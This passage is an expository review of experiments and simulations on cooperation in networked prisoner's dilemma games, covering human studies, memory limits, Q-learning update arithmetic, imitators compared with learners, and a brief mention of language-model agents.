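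For games without a single benefit-to-cost ratio, Rand and colleagues use a general form of the rule. The payoffs in the Madrid experiment give a value of 5.67, which is too low for eight neighbours. The same payoffs should have sustained cooperation among the 625 players with four neighbours in the 2012 experiment, but it declined. Rand and colleagues reply that this experiment ran only once on each network and that its participants were high-school students who may have experimented more.

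It is also unclear why the rule should apply to people. Rand and colleagues suggest that players might cooperate as long as they are no worse off than if everyone defected. When b exceeds kc, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the cost of helping all k. But in the weak dilemma a cooperator never earns less than zero, so the same motive should have sustained cooperation in both Spanish experiments. Rand and colleagues' results are good evidence that a fixed network can help people cooperate at low temptation, but weaker evidence for the exact threshold.

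### One move for all neighbours

In all these experiments, players had to treat their neighbours alike, so they could not use the partner-specific retaliation that protected reciprocators in the 2011 simulations. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction makes their game closer to a repeated public goods game than to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The single-move rule may also have shaped the finding about moods. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) points out that someone who could choose a move for each neighbour might cooperate with some and defect against others, and would then have no overall mood. Under the single-move rule, the same person has to make one move against all neighbours, and so looks either cooperative or uncooperative.

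Jia, Romić and colleagues tested the restriction directly in *Social networking agency and prosociality are inextricably linked in economic games* (2025). They had 735 people, in five groups, play a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice. The share of players who could choose a separate move for each neighbour was zero in the control group and rose in steps to 100 percent. The working paper, *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency* (2023), gives the payoffs as 4 for mutual cooperation, 6 for exploiting a cooperator and −2 for being exploited. These are the payoffs of a donation game with a temptation of 1.5 on the normalised scale.

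Only 14 percent of moves were cooperative when no player could choose a separate move for each neighbour, compared with over 80 percent when every player could, according to Kobe University (2025), where Romić works. The benefit of cooperating was three times the cost, so the b/c > k rule would predict that cooperation fails on a square lattice, where players have at least four neighbours. Most players in the control group defected nearly all the time, while most in the group with full freedom played something like tit-for-tat.

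The difference was already large in the first round, when players had no past moves to remember. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that people are more cooperative than the usual design lets them be. Expectations could also explain it, because opening with cooperation is less risky for players who know they can later withdraw it from a defector without harming anyone else, and who expect their neighbours to do the same.

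*Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* defends the usual design by arguing that if players choose a separate move for each neighbour, the network disappears, leaving a collection of independent games between pairs. In Vukov and colleagues' simulations, copying still connected the games, because a strategy that did well against one neighbour could spread to another. But the argument is largely true of people who do not copy one another, so the 80 percent is evidence for reciprocity between pairs. Since all five groups played on a lattice, the experiment cannot show whether the lattice contributed anything.

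In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011), participants chose separately for each partner whether to cooperate, over 30 rounds at a temptation of 1.6. They cooperated more when they could end a relationship and receive a new partner than when the network was fixed.

### Limiting what people remember

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled how much the players remembered, which none of the experiments above did. They divided 368 students into groups of eight and paired them at random for 150 rounds. Before each move, the screen showed what the two partners had done in their last L meetings, with L between 0 and 4. The students could not otherwise tell who their partners were, so they could use only the history on the screen. The payoffs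 were 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the normalised donation game at b = 2.

When players saw no history, cooperation fell from about 50 percent to about 10 percent. With one to four rounds of history, it fell at first, then recovered and ended above 50 percent. It was highest, at about 60 percent, when players saw two rounds, and significantly lower when they saw four. Between 70 and 80 percent of the students based their choice on how often their partner had cooperated.

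Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. Players with a longer record of mutual cooperation were less likely to defect. In the model fitted to the data, the chance of defecting after an unbroken record of cooperation is 30 percent with one round of memory, 9 percent with two and less than 1 percent with four. But players who saw more rounds also saw older defections, and after mutual defection they were less willing to cooperate again than players who saw only one round.

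Players without a history also could not tell partners apart, so memory alone does not explain the large jump from no memory to one round. The peak at two rounds may also depend on the length of the game. Each pair met only about 21 times, whereas most theories in which longer memory keeps helping assume endless games. The experiment had no lattice, but its players had partner-specific memory, and most cooperated at a temptation where single-move players on Rand and colleagues' rings did not sustain cooperation.

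### How a Q-learner chooses

Simulated players can also learn from their own experience instead of copying, as the Q-learners in Pi and colleagues' snowdrift game did. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each giving the long-run value of move a in situation s. The situation can be defined by the last moves, for instance the player's own move and the number of neighbours who cooperated. With four neighbours that makes ten situations, and the player has the same information as a moody conditional cooperator. After each round, it updates one entry:

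Q(s, a) → (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the payoff just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the estimate for the best move there. The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, and the discount factor γ determines how much future payoffs count. The player usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) uses α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 as typical values.

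Take the weak dilemma at b = 1.5, and a player who has just cooperated alongside three cooperative neighbours. Cooperating in this way forever would earn 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total, so let the estimate for cooperating be 30 and the estimate for defecting 28. The player now defects at random while the three neighbours cooperate again, and earns 4.5. Experience has taught it that neighbours often stop cooperating after it defects, so its best estimate for the new situation is only 20. The estimate for defecting becomes

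0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × (4.5 + 0.9 × 20) = 27.45

Defection earned 1.5 more than cooperation would have, yet its estimated value fell. At b = 2 the estimate would still fall, to 27.6, and it would rise only if b exceeded 3.33. If the neighbours did not react and the new situation was worth 30, the estimate would rise to 28.35 even at b = 1.5. A Q-learner can therefore keep cooperating despite the temptation to defect if its neighbours respond to its moves and it weights future payoffs heavily enough. With γ = 0 it would learn from the immediate payoff alone, and so learn to defect.

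This fits a result cited in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), in which raising the discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated, and the temptation to defect had little effect.

### Learners compared with imitators

*Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the temptation *b* for Q-learners on lattices with different shares of empty sites. Cooperation did not fall to zero as *b* rose on full or partly empty lattices, although it quickly dies out in similar conditions among players who imitate others under the Fermi rule. Players cooperated more on emptier lattices, and at low density the temptation hardly mattered. The paper attributes the survival of cooperation to players learning what happens when everyone defects. No one then earns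 the temptation payoff, however high it is, because a defector can get it only from a cooperator.

Cooperation survives more easily among learners than among imitators, though, because a learner can always choose either move and occasionally tries each at random. In the weak dilemma, a learner surrounded by defectors also earns nothing from either move, so it has little reason to stop cooperating. The full lattice settled into a mixture of cooperation and defection, far from the near-complete cooperation of Vukov's players.

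At low temptation, imitators can cooperate more than learning machines. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) compared update rules in a spatial public goods game with a multiplication factor of 4.4, equivalent to a temptation of about 1.04 in groups of five. Imitators under the Fermi rule settled at about 76 percent cooperation, while Q-learners ended in a mixed state that favoured neither cooperation nor defection. Players using MAPPO, a method that trains neural networks to choose moves, were all defecting after about 100 rounds of training. They approached full cooperation only when the modellers added a reward for cooperation nearby, which changes the incentives and not just how players learn.

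These studies use different games, but together they suggest that temptation affects cooperation less among learners than among imitators. Learners avoid the sudden collapse, but they can miss the high cooperation that imitators reach when temptation is low. The Q-learners usually choose one move for all neighbours, as in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), so, like the students in Madrid, they cannot single out a defector.

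*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) adapted Rand and colleagues' ring experiment for language models, again allowing each player only one move per round towards all neighbours. The fixed network had stabilised cooperation among people but did not among these 2024 models, which were much weaker than current ones.
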